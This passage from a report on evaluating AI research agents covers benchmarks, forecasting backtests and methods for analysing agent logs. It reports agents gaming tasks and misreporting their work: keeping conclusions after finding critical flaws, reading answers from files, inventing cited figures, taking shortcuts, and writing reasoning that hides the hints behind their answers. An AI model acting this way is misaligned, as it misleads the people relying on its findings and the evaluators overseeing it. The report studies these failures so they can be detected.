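Suppose an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it covers 3 of the review's 10 facts, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.36.

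A true fact counts against precision if the review doesn't mention it, and the judge is given only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so an F1 of 0.36 doesn't mean that 64% of the agent's statements are false. The labels are also hard to assign. Two doctors agreed on 69% of the precision labels, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often. High scores are possible, since the reviews' own conclusions got 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers.

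The main experiment used 268 reviews that appeared after the training cutoffs of the eight original systems. The table shows the average F1 for three of those systems' models, two open-weight models added later, and OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which had the best clean-room score of the original eight:

| Agent | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
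| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system did worse in the clean room than on the open web. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web performance came from finding the review rather than combining studies. The filter may have caused some of the drop by removing useful pages, but the manual check suggests that this accounts for only a small part of it.

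Once the filter was on, searching improved no model's score by more than 0.022 over its score with no tools, which is below the 0.037 that the experiment could reliably detect. GPT-5.1 and Gemini scored higher without tools. The three proprietary models in the table can't have trained on these reviews, but they may well have trained on the older studies that the reviews summarise. A clean-room score therefore still mixes recalled medical knowledge with gathered evidence, and an evaluator needs the no-tools score to interpret it.

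Newer models have made some progress. SciConBench's live dashboard adds reviews every month and keeps a fixed core set for comparison over time. Jung and colleagues report that in the September 2026 results, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, and six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These results come from 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, so they can be compared only roughly with the earlier 0.337. Models released in 2026 may also have trained on the earliest of those reviews.

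A doctor would find the clean room test's conditions odd, because a competent researcher starts by reading a good review if one exists. The test is more relevant to questions that nobody has reviewed yet, where an agent has to combine the studies itself.

### Inventing the world

If a task takes place in a fictional world, the agent can't recall the answer or look it up. ProteinWorld used invented proteins but also supplied every probability. DiscoveryWorld, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024, leaves the whole investigation to the agent. Its 120 tasks take place on Planet X, a space colony where the agent may have to trace an outbreak of illness or find the equation that governs a quantum reactor.

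Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) describes a benchmark that separately scores whether an agent completed the task, followed a scientific process and understood its discovery. An agent that guesses the cause of an outbreak can therefore get credit for the answer but not for its process or understanding. Some of the best systems completed about 20% of the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for people with advanced science degrees. Those systems were about a year old in April 2026, so the gap may be much smaller now.

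Other benchmarks alter the laws of nature. NewtonBench, for example, changes Newton's law of gravity so that the force is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises recent physics benchmarks for mostly changing the numbers in famous laws and telling the agent which quantities matter, so an agent can start with the law it remembers and adjust the exponent. *DiscoverPhysics* instead uses hand-designed worlds with unusual forces. The agent places test particles, watches their noisy paths and revises its hypothesis.

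An agent might also learn that these tests always contain a strange law and report one without good evidence. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a control for this. Fourteen of its basic scenes each change one physical law, but another is an ordinary room with three balls and a grey tile that has no effect on their motion, so an agent that reports a new force there has made it up.

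*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much memory helps when only part of a law is new. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, contains 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each problem, language-model agents proposed variants of a published formula, and a judge chose a simple, physically plausible one. The researchers then built a simulator that follows the chosen variant, with noise based on real data. The agent under test starts with no observations and chooses which inputs to try.

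Huang and colleagues also checked which published formulas the 14 tested models knew. They gave each model only a description of the input and output variables and asked for the formula five times. A model counted as recalling a formula if at least three of its attempts had the right structure. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by every model, 61 by some models, and 46 by none.

Models recovered at least the published form of a law in 92% of simulator runs when all of them knew the formula, and in 61% when none did. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of runs, whether or not they knew the original. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published form, but none found the full altered law.

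Agents found the missing term less often in well-known laws, although remembering most of a formula might be expected to help. Perhaps the familiar formula fitted well enough that agents stopped looking. But the groups also contain different problems, and the new terms may have been harder to detect in the well-known laws. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the altered laws, including 39% of those based on formulas that no model had recalled, while GPT-4o-mini recovered none.

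If variants must be plausible, an agent can still rely partly on memory. For example, one variant adds a term to a formula for earthquake shaking to account for the energy that waves lose as they travel through rock. A seismologist might suggest that term before seeing any data.

Making the laws stranger would close this gap, but it would also penalise expertise. Scientists use what they know to decide which explanations to test, and that knowledge can mislead them in a world with arbitrary laws. An agent may therefore score poorly in such a world because of expectations that would serve it well in a real laboratory.

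### Asking about events after training

A model can't recall an event that happened after its training ended, so the cleanest test is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. Because this can take months or years, researchers often run backtests instead, in which they give a model only the information available on some past date and ask what happened next. Backtests are prone to all three leaks.

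Answers can leak from training because a model's published cutoff date doesn't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it didn't know when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this could have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. They recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the events in the test questions, or using only events after the model's release.

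The search tool is a bigger source of leaks. Search engines let users exclude pages from after a chosen date, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked how well this works:

| Search engine | Questions | At least one page with major later information | Answer directly revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 393 | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 389 | 81% | 55% |

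Some pages had the wrong date, and others had changed since publication. Links to newer stories gave away some outcomes, and so did the absence of information that a page would otherwise have contained. These leaks accounted for nearly all of a model's apparent forecasting skill. With leak-free pages, its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at or stated the answer, the score improved to 0.10.

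*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters searches by date, uses a language model to catch leaks in the results, restricts the dates that other tools can return, and blocks the websites that publish the outcomes. Such filters can still bias a test. Paleka and colleagues note that the original version of a discarded page may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster in the past would have read it and might have been misled, so removing it makes the agent look better than it is.

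Date filters also don't stop a search engine from using later information to rank pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, one of the top results explained how the US Electoral College works. The article contains no later information, but the search engine links it to that date because of the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A frozen archive of old pages with an equally old or very simple search method would avoid this, though it would probably find less.

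None of these measures removes what the model learned in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes TimeSPEC, a system that breaks the reasons for a forecast into single claims and checks when each one became known. If a claim is too recent, TimeSPEC generates the forecast again using only verified claims. This checks the stated reasons, but the model could still select reasons that fit an outcome it learned in training.

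*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates how much leakage has improved a model's average score, then corrects for it. The method uses the time between each question's outcome and the model's training cutoff, along with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as a human crowd's forecast. Separating leakage from legitimate knowledge is hard because a model's error would vary with distance from its cutoff even without leakage. The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't identify which forecasts were affected by leakage, and a wrong cutoff date could distort it.

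Leaks from the question are easier to prevent. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had answers someone could deduce from the date of the test. Researchers can prevent this by using a question only if either outcome could have been known by then. Questions generated from old news are harder to repair. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

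Questions about recent facts can test search as well as forecasting. *LiveBrowseComp* presents a benchmark of 335 human-written questions about facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets. Much of the models' apparent search ability on BrowseComp therefore seems to have depended on already knowing what to look for.

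Asking about new events is more realistic than inventing a world, because agents can still use their general expertise. However, the questions become less useful as newer models learn the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* also leaves out widely reported events, because models might learn about them quickly through further training. Its questions therefore cover obscure facts about subjects such as films, games, sports and earthquakes, where a specialist's background knowledge may help less than it would in medicine or engineering.

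### When memory and retrieved text disagree

An agent has to choose when the answer it remembers differs from the one its search results point to. *LiveBrowseComp* created a related situation by removing every document that supported the correct answer from a searchable collection, leaving irrelevant and misleadingly similar documents. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% when they searched this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

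*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as dependence on memory, with agents using search to confirm their guesses and failing when they find no confirmation. But if the agents had simply trusted their memory over the documents, their scores would have stayed near 26%. Instead, they gave up many answers they could have remembered correctly. This may have been reasonable, because failing to find support in a collection that should contain it is some evidence against an answer. An agent that then admits it found nothing has behaved much better than one that gives a wrong answer, but both score zero.

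When the supporting documents were available, agents often seemed to ignore them. Across four models, a supporting document influenced the reasoning or the answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some of these documents may have supported just one of several clues in a question, so an agent could easily have missed their relevance. Together, the two results don't fit a rule that agents always rely on memory or always rely on retrieved text. Pham Van and Tran's experiments showed that neither rule would be right for every collection of documents.

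### Citations that come after the answer

An agent can settle on an answer from memory, then search for a page that supports it and cite that page. In the nightly-job example, one agent might learn the cause from an old incident report it found during the task, while another might remember the cause from training and look up the report afterwards. Both would write the same sentence with the same correct citation, so checking the citation can't show which agent relied on the report.

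The second agent's conclusion can still be supported despite this order. Scientists often start with a hunch and then look for evidence, which supports the hunch only if the search could have gone against it. Suppose an agent searches until it finds a page that agrees with its answer, and it finds one 90% of the time when the answer is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a probability of 0.2 to only 0.27. If the agent would find such a page just 5% of the time when the answer is false, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 0.82. The agent's report and citation could look the same in both cases.

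The queries in *LiveBrowseComp* show that agents often search for their own ideas, but they don't show how often an agent had already reached a conclusion. Jung and colleagues found a clearer failure in their agents' logs, where some conclusions reported treatment effect sizes that appeared in none of the retrieved sources. The prompt had told the agents to cite all claims from search results and never to fabricate anything. The agents had either recalled or invented those numbers, so any citation to a retrieved source for them would be wrong.

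An evaluator could test whether a cited page affected the agent's conclusion by removing or reversing the page's claim, as Zhang and Li did with their data, and doing the same in any other pages that repeat it. A filter like SciConBench's could give the agent the edited pages, because it already handles every page before the agent sees it.

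## Studies of agents' work logs

An agent's work log records when the agent proposed an explanation, ran a test, read the result and revised its view, so it shows whether the conclusion came before or after the evidence. For example, a log may show whether the agent found an answer in the source it cites or remembered the answer and looked up the source afterwards.

The tool calls and results in a log are more trustworthy than the model's reasoning. The software around the model records the calls and results, so there is little doubt that a test ran or what it returned. The model writes the reasoning itself and may leave out or misdescribe what led to its answer. If a complete log contains no timing test, the agent didn't run one, but an agent that did run one may have taken the result into account without commenting on it.

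### Turning a log into a graph

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs of agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. Four domains had a known procedure to follow, such as running a molecular simulation. Three required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or infer a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, fell in between.

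To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers turned logs into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, final answers or commitments, then drew arrows between related steps. A commitment means sticking to an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support, and an update is an arrow from one hypothesis to a revised one.

Here is an invented log from the nightly-job example, where the job normally takes 30 minutes:

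| Step | What the log contains | Label | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The change probably slowed the job" | Hypothesis | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 2 | Agent times the new version | Test | Step 3 |
| 3 | 41 minutes | Evidence | Step 6 |
| 4 | Agent times the old version on the same machine | Test | Step 5 |
| 5 | 40 minutes | Evidence | Nothing |
| 6 | "The job takes 11 minutes longer than usual" | Judgment | Step 7 |
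| 7 | "The change caused the slowdown" | Final answer and commitment | – |

To detect unused evidence, a program looks for evidence with no arrow from it to a hypothesis, judgment or commitment. In this log it finds step 5, the reading that matters because it shows that the old version is almost as slow on that machine. If the agent had used this reading, the graph would have an arrow marked "contradicts" from step 5 to the hypothesis, and an arrow marked "updates to" from that hypothesis to a new one, such as that the machine was busy.

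### What the graphs contained

The table gives the percentage of logs that contained each pattern:

| Pattern | All logs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Claim not tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one claim | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

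These percentages appear to come from a sample of 626 logs rather than all 25,000 runs. A passage in the paper's appendix gives very different figures for two of the models, including revision rates of 4% and 1%, but only the figures in the table fit the overall results.

In one log, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It retrieved a list of 20 candidates, including the correct one, and wrote that it was looking at the list. It then tested a compound with 16 carbon atoms, although every candidate on the list had 18. In another log, Claude simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule, an isopropyl ester, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted that molecule as its final answer.

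Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out scientific procedures but don't reason scientifically, and that better software around the model won't fix this. In their analysis of success rates, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, compared with 1.5% for the choice between two common ways of connecting a model to its tools. They didn't test more elaborate designs, such as several agents checking each other's work.

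They also tried starting agents partway through a successful run. In tasks with a known procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to improve results. In the harder domains, agents did better only when they received nearly the whole run. According to the paper's abstract, the reasoning patterns persisted even then. But for this experiment the paper reports success rates, which can't show whether agents with a head start used more of their evidence.

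### Does every result need a comment?

The claim that agents ignored evidence in 68% of logs counts any log with at least one unused result, even if the agent used all the others. Longer logs are therefore more likely to be counted. If an agent leaves each result unused 10% of the time, independently, a log with 5 results has a 41% chance of containing an unused one, and a log with 20 results has an 88% chance. Claude, the most successful of the three models, also had the most logs with unused evidence, perhaps partly because it tended to make the most tool calls.

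The labelling rules probably raise the figure further. Every tool result counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was copied. The rules also don't allow an arrow from evidence directly to a test, so if an agent reads a list of files and opens the right one without comment, the list counts as unused. This may be why unused evidence was more common in the domains with a known procedure (82% of logs) than in those that required hypotheses (60%).

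An agent is right to move on without comment from a result with a likelihood ratio of 1. But an uneventful result can be informative, as a fast reading is in the nightly-job example, so an evaluator has to judge how informative a result was before counting it as ignored.

The figure for logs with no belief update has a similar problem, because the graph records an update only when the agent revises a hypothesis. The colleague whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.86 after a slow reading has updated correctly, but her graph would show no update because she still thinks the change was at fault. An agent whose first hypothesis was right would also have nothing to revise.

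Nor does the 26% mean that agents stood firm against contrary evidence in the other 74% of logs, since many of those may have contained none. A better comparison is with logs where a contradiction led to no revision or alternative hypothesis. Claude had such a contradiction in 23% of its logs and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 24% and 21%. (One log can contain both patterns.)

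### Checking the labels

Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 logs. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. Nearly all the verdicts were "correct", which makes these rates less reassuring. Two reviewers who each chose "correct" at random 96% of the time would agree about 92% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version that assumes chance agreement of 50%, which gives 0.853. The higher value reflects how rare disagreements were, but the low kappa shows that the reviewers seldom agreed on which labels were wrong. One reviewer accepted 87.1% of the arrows and another 99.8%.

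The reviewers also appear to have checked only the labels and arrows the model had produced. Unused evidence shows up as a missing arrow, so the reviewers could learn little about it by checking existing arrows. The model was instructed to leave out an arrow if it was uncertain, which makes evidence look unused more often. It also read each log in 20-message windows that started 15 messages apart. A result in message 15 and its first use in message 21 would not appear in the same window, so the model could easily miss the connection.

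The study's examples are convincing and show that agents make these mistakes, but the exact rates are much less certain. The study also doesn't establish that logs with these patterns were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

### Newer models that find a flaw and report the result anyway

Much stronger models have appeared since. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 logs from eight agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent worked on 100 tasks based on published research, from the first idea to a written report. The paper uses a different method, so its rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

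They compiled a list of 45 kinds of failure instead of drawing graphs, and had an AI agent judge the logs against it. The judge could run code and open every file the original agent had produced. In 82.5% of the logs, it found that the original agent had identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In 77.5%, the method didn't support the conclusion. In 43.8%, the original agent succeeded for the wrong reason.

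In one task, an agent was supposed to learn from training data how to solve a type of equation. It noticed that a description file gave the exact solution, sin(π*x*), and submitted that formula without reading the data. Its error was close to zero. The problem was visible in one line of the code but not in the final answer.

Access to the files made the judge more reliable. On 50 logs that experts had also labelled, it found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 85.4% of the failures it reported. A single call to Claude Opus 5 with only the log found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked. However, the 82.5% figure is for a group of failures that Fei and colleagues treat as less certain, because identifying them takes more judgment than spotting a mismatch between a report and a file. The agents had to review their own work at the end of every task,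 which gave them many opportunities to mention a flaw. Mentioning a flaw isn't a fault if the agent also makes its conclusion more cautious.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) gives a narrower example with a known answer. Agents searched scanned financial records in which some printed figures were wrong but could be caught by checking the totals. On the seven tasks with such errors, agents succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 41% on the others. In 30 of the failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right figure, but the agent reported the printed one. An evaluator who read only the answers would probably assume that these agents had never checked.

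### Did the agent ever see the answer?

Some checks on a log don't depend on the agent's reasoning at all. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) covers agents that answer multiple-choice questions by running a simulator. The researchers replayed the simulations from 5,773 logs and, for the questions with numerical answers, searched the output for the correct value. They split accuracy into

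accuracy = *p* × *s* × *c* + unsupported correct answers

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent computed the correct value, *s* is the share of those in which it saw the value, and *c* is the share of those in which it gave that value as its answer. For example, suppose *p* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.9. Their product is about 0.65. If the agent's accuracy is 0.70, then 5 percentage points came from correct answers it gave without seeing the value, such as guesses or choosing the nearest option.

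This check catches lucky guesses without an LLM judge. It can miss a guess if the same number appears in the output as the value of something else. An agent may also see the right value but still answer from memory, as many did in Zhang and Li's experiments.

Other log checks compare what an agent claims at the end with what it did. The checks in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) flagged 117 runs, 112 of them because the agent's final message contained a claim that the log didn't support. The benchmark's outcome test had passed 71 of the 117.

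### A rubric for guessing

When no program can search for the right value, evaluators can use a rubric. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wrote one for finding tasks that agents can pass by guessing. Graders look for signs such as a small set of possible answers or options that are easy to eliminate. They give a score of 0 if the log contains no evidence of this problem, 1 for possible evidence, 2 for a clear problem that doesn't seem to affect the result, and 3 for a clear problem that changes whether the agent passes.

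The researchers found such tasks in CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Some agents correctly answered "<0.05" for a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, without completing the analysis. This is a good guess because so many published p-values are below 0.05. Another task required an agent to run three programs and report the labels on a plot, but the labels were also in the plotting code. GPT-5.4 read them there without running the programs. By this report's definition, gathered evidence supported that answer, but the answer didn't show that the agent could reproduce the result.

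The log can also show that an agent used knowledge it recalled. In a security test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that wasn't in its prompt or any tool result, and wrote that the key was known. The human grader and both LLM judges scored this 1 because they weren't sure whether using public knowledge broke the rules.

The rubric's accuracy depends on which model is the judge. For guessing, GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of the logs that people considered clear problems and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 44% of the clear problems and 6% of the others. A flag from GPT-5.4 therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6.6. If one log in ten has a problem, a flag raises the probability that a log has one to about 0.42, so a person still needs to check it. These error rates come from only 79 logs checked by people, who could see the judges' verdicts as they graded.

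### Right answers from shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in written solutions to mathematics and science problems rather than in the logs of tool-using agents. They count a correct solution as "hacked" if it uses guessing, a search or a remembered formula in place of the step the problem was meant to test, and doesn't otherwise establish the answer. Testing every possible case doesn't count as a hack, but checking a remembered answer against one condition does if other answers could also meet that condition.

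The share of hacked solutions rose from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers were hacked. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

An LLM judge produced these figures. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, it found only 61% of the hacks, so Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But their published figures imply that the judge also flagged about 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. With those error rates, it would overcount hacks whenever the true share was below about 30%. The judge flagged almost nothing on ordinary problems, so its false-alarm rate must be lower there, but the hack rates reported for harder problems may be too high or too low.

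A hacked solution can also have a well-supported answer. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested numbers in that range, and stopped when a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it. The solution doesn't show the skill the problem was meant to test, but every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the six primes are correct.

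The researchers also tried telling a model not to use shortcuts and to decline if it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction eliminated many shortcuts but also reduced the number of sound solutions.

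### When an error in the log doesn't matter

A conclusion can be supported even when the reasoning contains a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 correct answers whose reasoning contained an error. Eight of the errors were in ideas the model was only exploring or later fixed, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the other two answers lacked a valid argument. In one of these, about how an added part changes a violin's vibrations, the model got the direction of a change right for the wrong reason.

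Estimates of how often agents succeed by luck or bad reasoning vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) classified 122 of 1,136 successful coding runs (10.7%) as lucky because the agent had followed a weak process. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig's study of simulated light signals, reports results that looked right but rested on incorrect reasoning in 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, reviewed all 413 correct logs from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no shortcuts.

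The tasks probably explain much of this difference. An agent can easily guess the colour of a line on a plot but is unlikely to guess correctly a growth rate that it has to calculate from several years of tables. The studies also use different definitions. A coding agent that works haphazardly but then runs thorough tests may have good evidence that its repair works, even if *AgentLens* would call the run lucky.

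### What the agent doesn't write down

All these methods are limited because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to that answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

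If an agent's log contains no mention of a shortcut, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't take one. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of its answers and mentions it in 25% of those. When an answer doesn't mention the hint, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and the probability that the model used the hint falls only from 0.5 to 0.43. An agent's admission that it guessed is much stronger evidence that it did, because an agent that worked out its answer has little reason to say that it guessed.

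Both models date from early 2025, and answering a short question with a hint is unlike carrying out a long investigation. A model can use a hint without writing anything, but an agent that analyses a large dataset has to make tool calls, which the software records. Later work still gives reasons for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was looking at a list of molecules and then tested one that wasn't on it. In most of Sobotka and colleagues' games, their probe was also more accurate than the models' own statements.

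Training alone may not solve this. In NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, an assistant professor there who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, discusses whether current training methods encourage models to write reasoning that reflects how they reached their answers. "I would say the chances are not very high", he said.

Zhang and Li changed a result and reran the agent, a method that does not rely on the agent's written reasoning. In the invented log, the old version's running time could be changed from 40 minutes to 30. If the agent still blames the code change just as confidently over repeated runs, the comparison had no effect on its conclusion.

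## Checks on finished reports

Changing a result and rerunning the agent requires access to the agent and its data, but many people who rely on an agent's findings have only the written report. They can still check the report by splitting it into individual claims and finding the result or source the agent offers for each. They can then ask whether that evidence is relevant to the claim, whether it is strong enough to support the claim as worded, and what is missing.

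### Marking a six-sentence report

Suppose the agent in the nightly-job example hands in this invented report:

> The new version of the job took 41 minutes, compared with the usual 30. The old version took 40 minutes on the same machine. The code change is still clearly the cause of the slowdown. It makes the job read the customer table twice. Every job that uses this code will now be slower. A backup was running during both tests and may have slowed them.

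According to the work log, the agent looked up the usual running time, timed each version once, and listed the programs running during each test. It never opened the changed code or timed any other job.

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The new version took 41 minutes, not 30 | One timing and the monitoring records | Supported |
| The old version took 40 minutes | One timing | Supported |
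| The change is clearly the cause | One timing for it, one against it | Contrary result left the conclusion unchanged |
| The job reads the customer table twice | None | Detail that no observation supplied |
| Every job that uses this code will be slower | Timings of one job | Over-claim |
| The backup may have slowed both tests | Two lists of running programs | Correctly hedged |

The old version's time should have made the agent less confident that the change was at fault. With the team's figures, the slow reading for the new version gives a probability of 0.5 that the change was at fault. Suppose the old version would also run this slowly 10% of the time if the change were at fault, and 80% of the time if something else were. The likelihood ratio is then 1/8, and the probability falls to 0.11.

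The claim about the backup passes because it doesn't overstate the evidence. The agent saw the backup running but never measured its effect, so "The backup caused the slowdown" would have claimed too much, even though the backup is now a more likely explanation than the code change.

Half of the claims pass, but the team asked about the cause, so a score of 50% would overstate how well the report answers their question. The agent also left out an obvious test, which was to time both versions again after the backup finished.

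### Signs in the text and their innocent explanations

An evaluator without the log has to rely on the wording, which can suggest a fault but rarely proves one.

| Failure | Signs in the text | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Over-claim | "Clearly", "proves" or "every" after one test; a conclusion about cases the agent didn't test; a single cause named after several things changed at once | Earlier work already justifies the wider claim; the test was decisive |
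| Contrary result left the conclusion unchanged | "Still" or "nevertheless" without a reason; a contrary figure that the conclusion never mentions; the same stated confidence before and after | The test was weak; the earlier evidence was so strong that the right update is too small to notice |
| Detail that no observation supplied | An exact number, name or mechanism without a source; a described step with no matching code | Ordinary background knowledge; information in the prompt; a figure calculated from logged results; an incomplete log |

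Unchanged confidence after a contrary result suggests under-updating, but the correct update is sometimes too small to change the wording. An agent that starts at 0.99 and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 should end at 0.98, and few writers would describe those two probabilities differently. In the nightly-job report, the agent could also argue that the comparison meant little because the backup slowed everything so much, but then its probability should stay near 0.5, which is too low for the word "clearly".

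When a report includes a detail that appears nowhere in the log, a reviewer can check whether it could be background knowledge. An agent can know from training that backups slow a machine down, but not how often a team's private program reads the customer table. Unless the prompt or an unlogged file contained that information, the agent made it up.

Over-claims about causes are common in research and have a standard form. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a setting at the same time, then credits its own method with the improvement. The agent hasn't found out which change caused it. A p-value for the difference doesn't help, because software can calculate one without checking whether the test was appropriate or large enough.

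### Comparing a report with a published finding

When researchers have already answered a question, an evaluator can compare the agent's claims with theirs. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took 30 published papers on the behaviour of language models and gave agents a research question from each, along with the datasets and the measure of success, but withheld the experimental design and the conclusion. Much as in SciConBench, software splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's into single claims, and an LLM judge matches them to give an F1 score.

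Most of the runs date from August 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 and sorts each agent's wrong claims into four kinds, in percent:

| Agent | F1 | Contradicts the paper | Off the question | Too general | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 46.7 | 65.5 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 41.9 | 70.9 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
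| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 37.9 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 31.9 | 42.0 | 47.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Scores also varied a lot between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Agents may have read some of the papers in training, but they did no better overall on papers published before their training cutoffs than on later ones of similar difficulty. Some of those comparisons use only one or two papers.

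A language model compared the agent's log with the original paper and classified each error by where it began: planning, coding, running the experiment or drawing the conclusion. The researchers then reviewed these classifications. Most errors began in planning or in drawing the conclusion. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, for example, the original researchers removed every sign of a patient's race from the notes, then added back a single label. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race.

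Yet the paper reprints a report on this task in which the agent wrote that it had redacted such clues. Either the agent misdescribed its work or the researchers' summary is too broad. A reader would need the code to find out which.

### Claims that match the paper but not the data

FIRE-Bench can reward a conclusion that the agent's own results don't establish. One agent tested how well GPT-3.5 finds the relevant document among 20. The model was right 53.4% of the time when the document came early, 42.7% when it was in the middle, and 45.1% when it came late. The agent concluded that middle positions were the worst, which matches the published finding. But its significance test found no significant difference between the middle and the end. If accuracy were the same in both positions, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The results established only that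 the model did better with early positions than with the other two.

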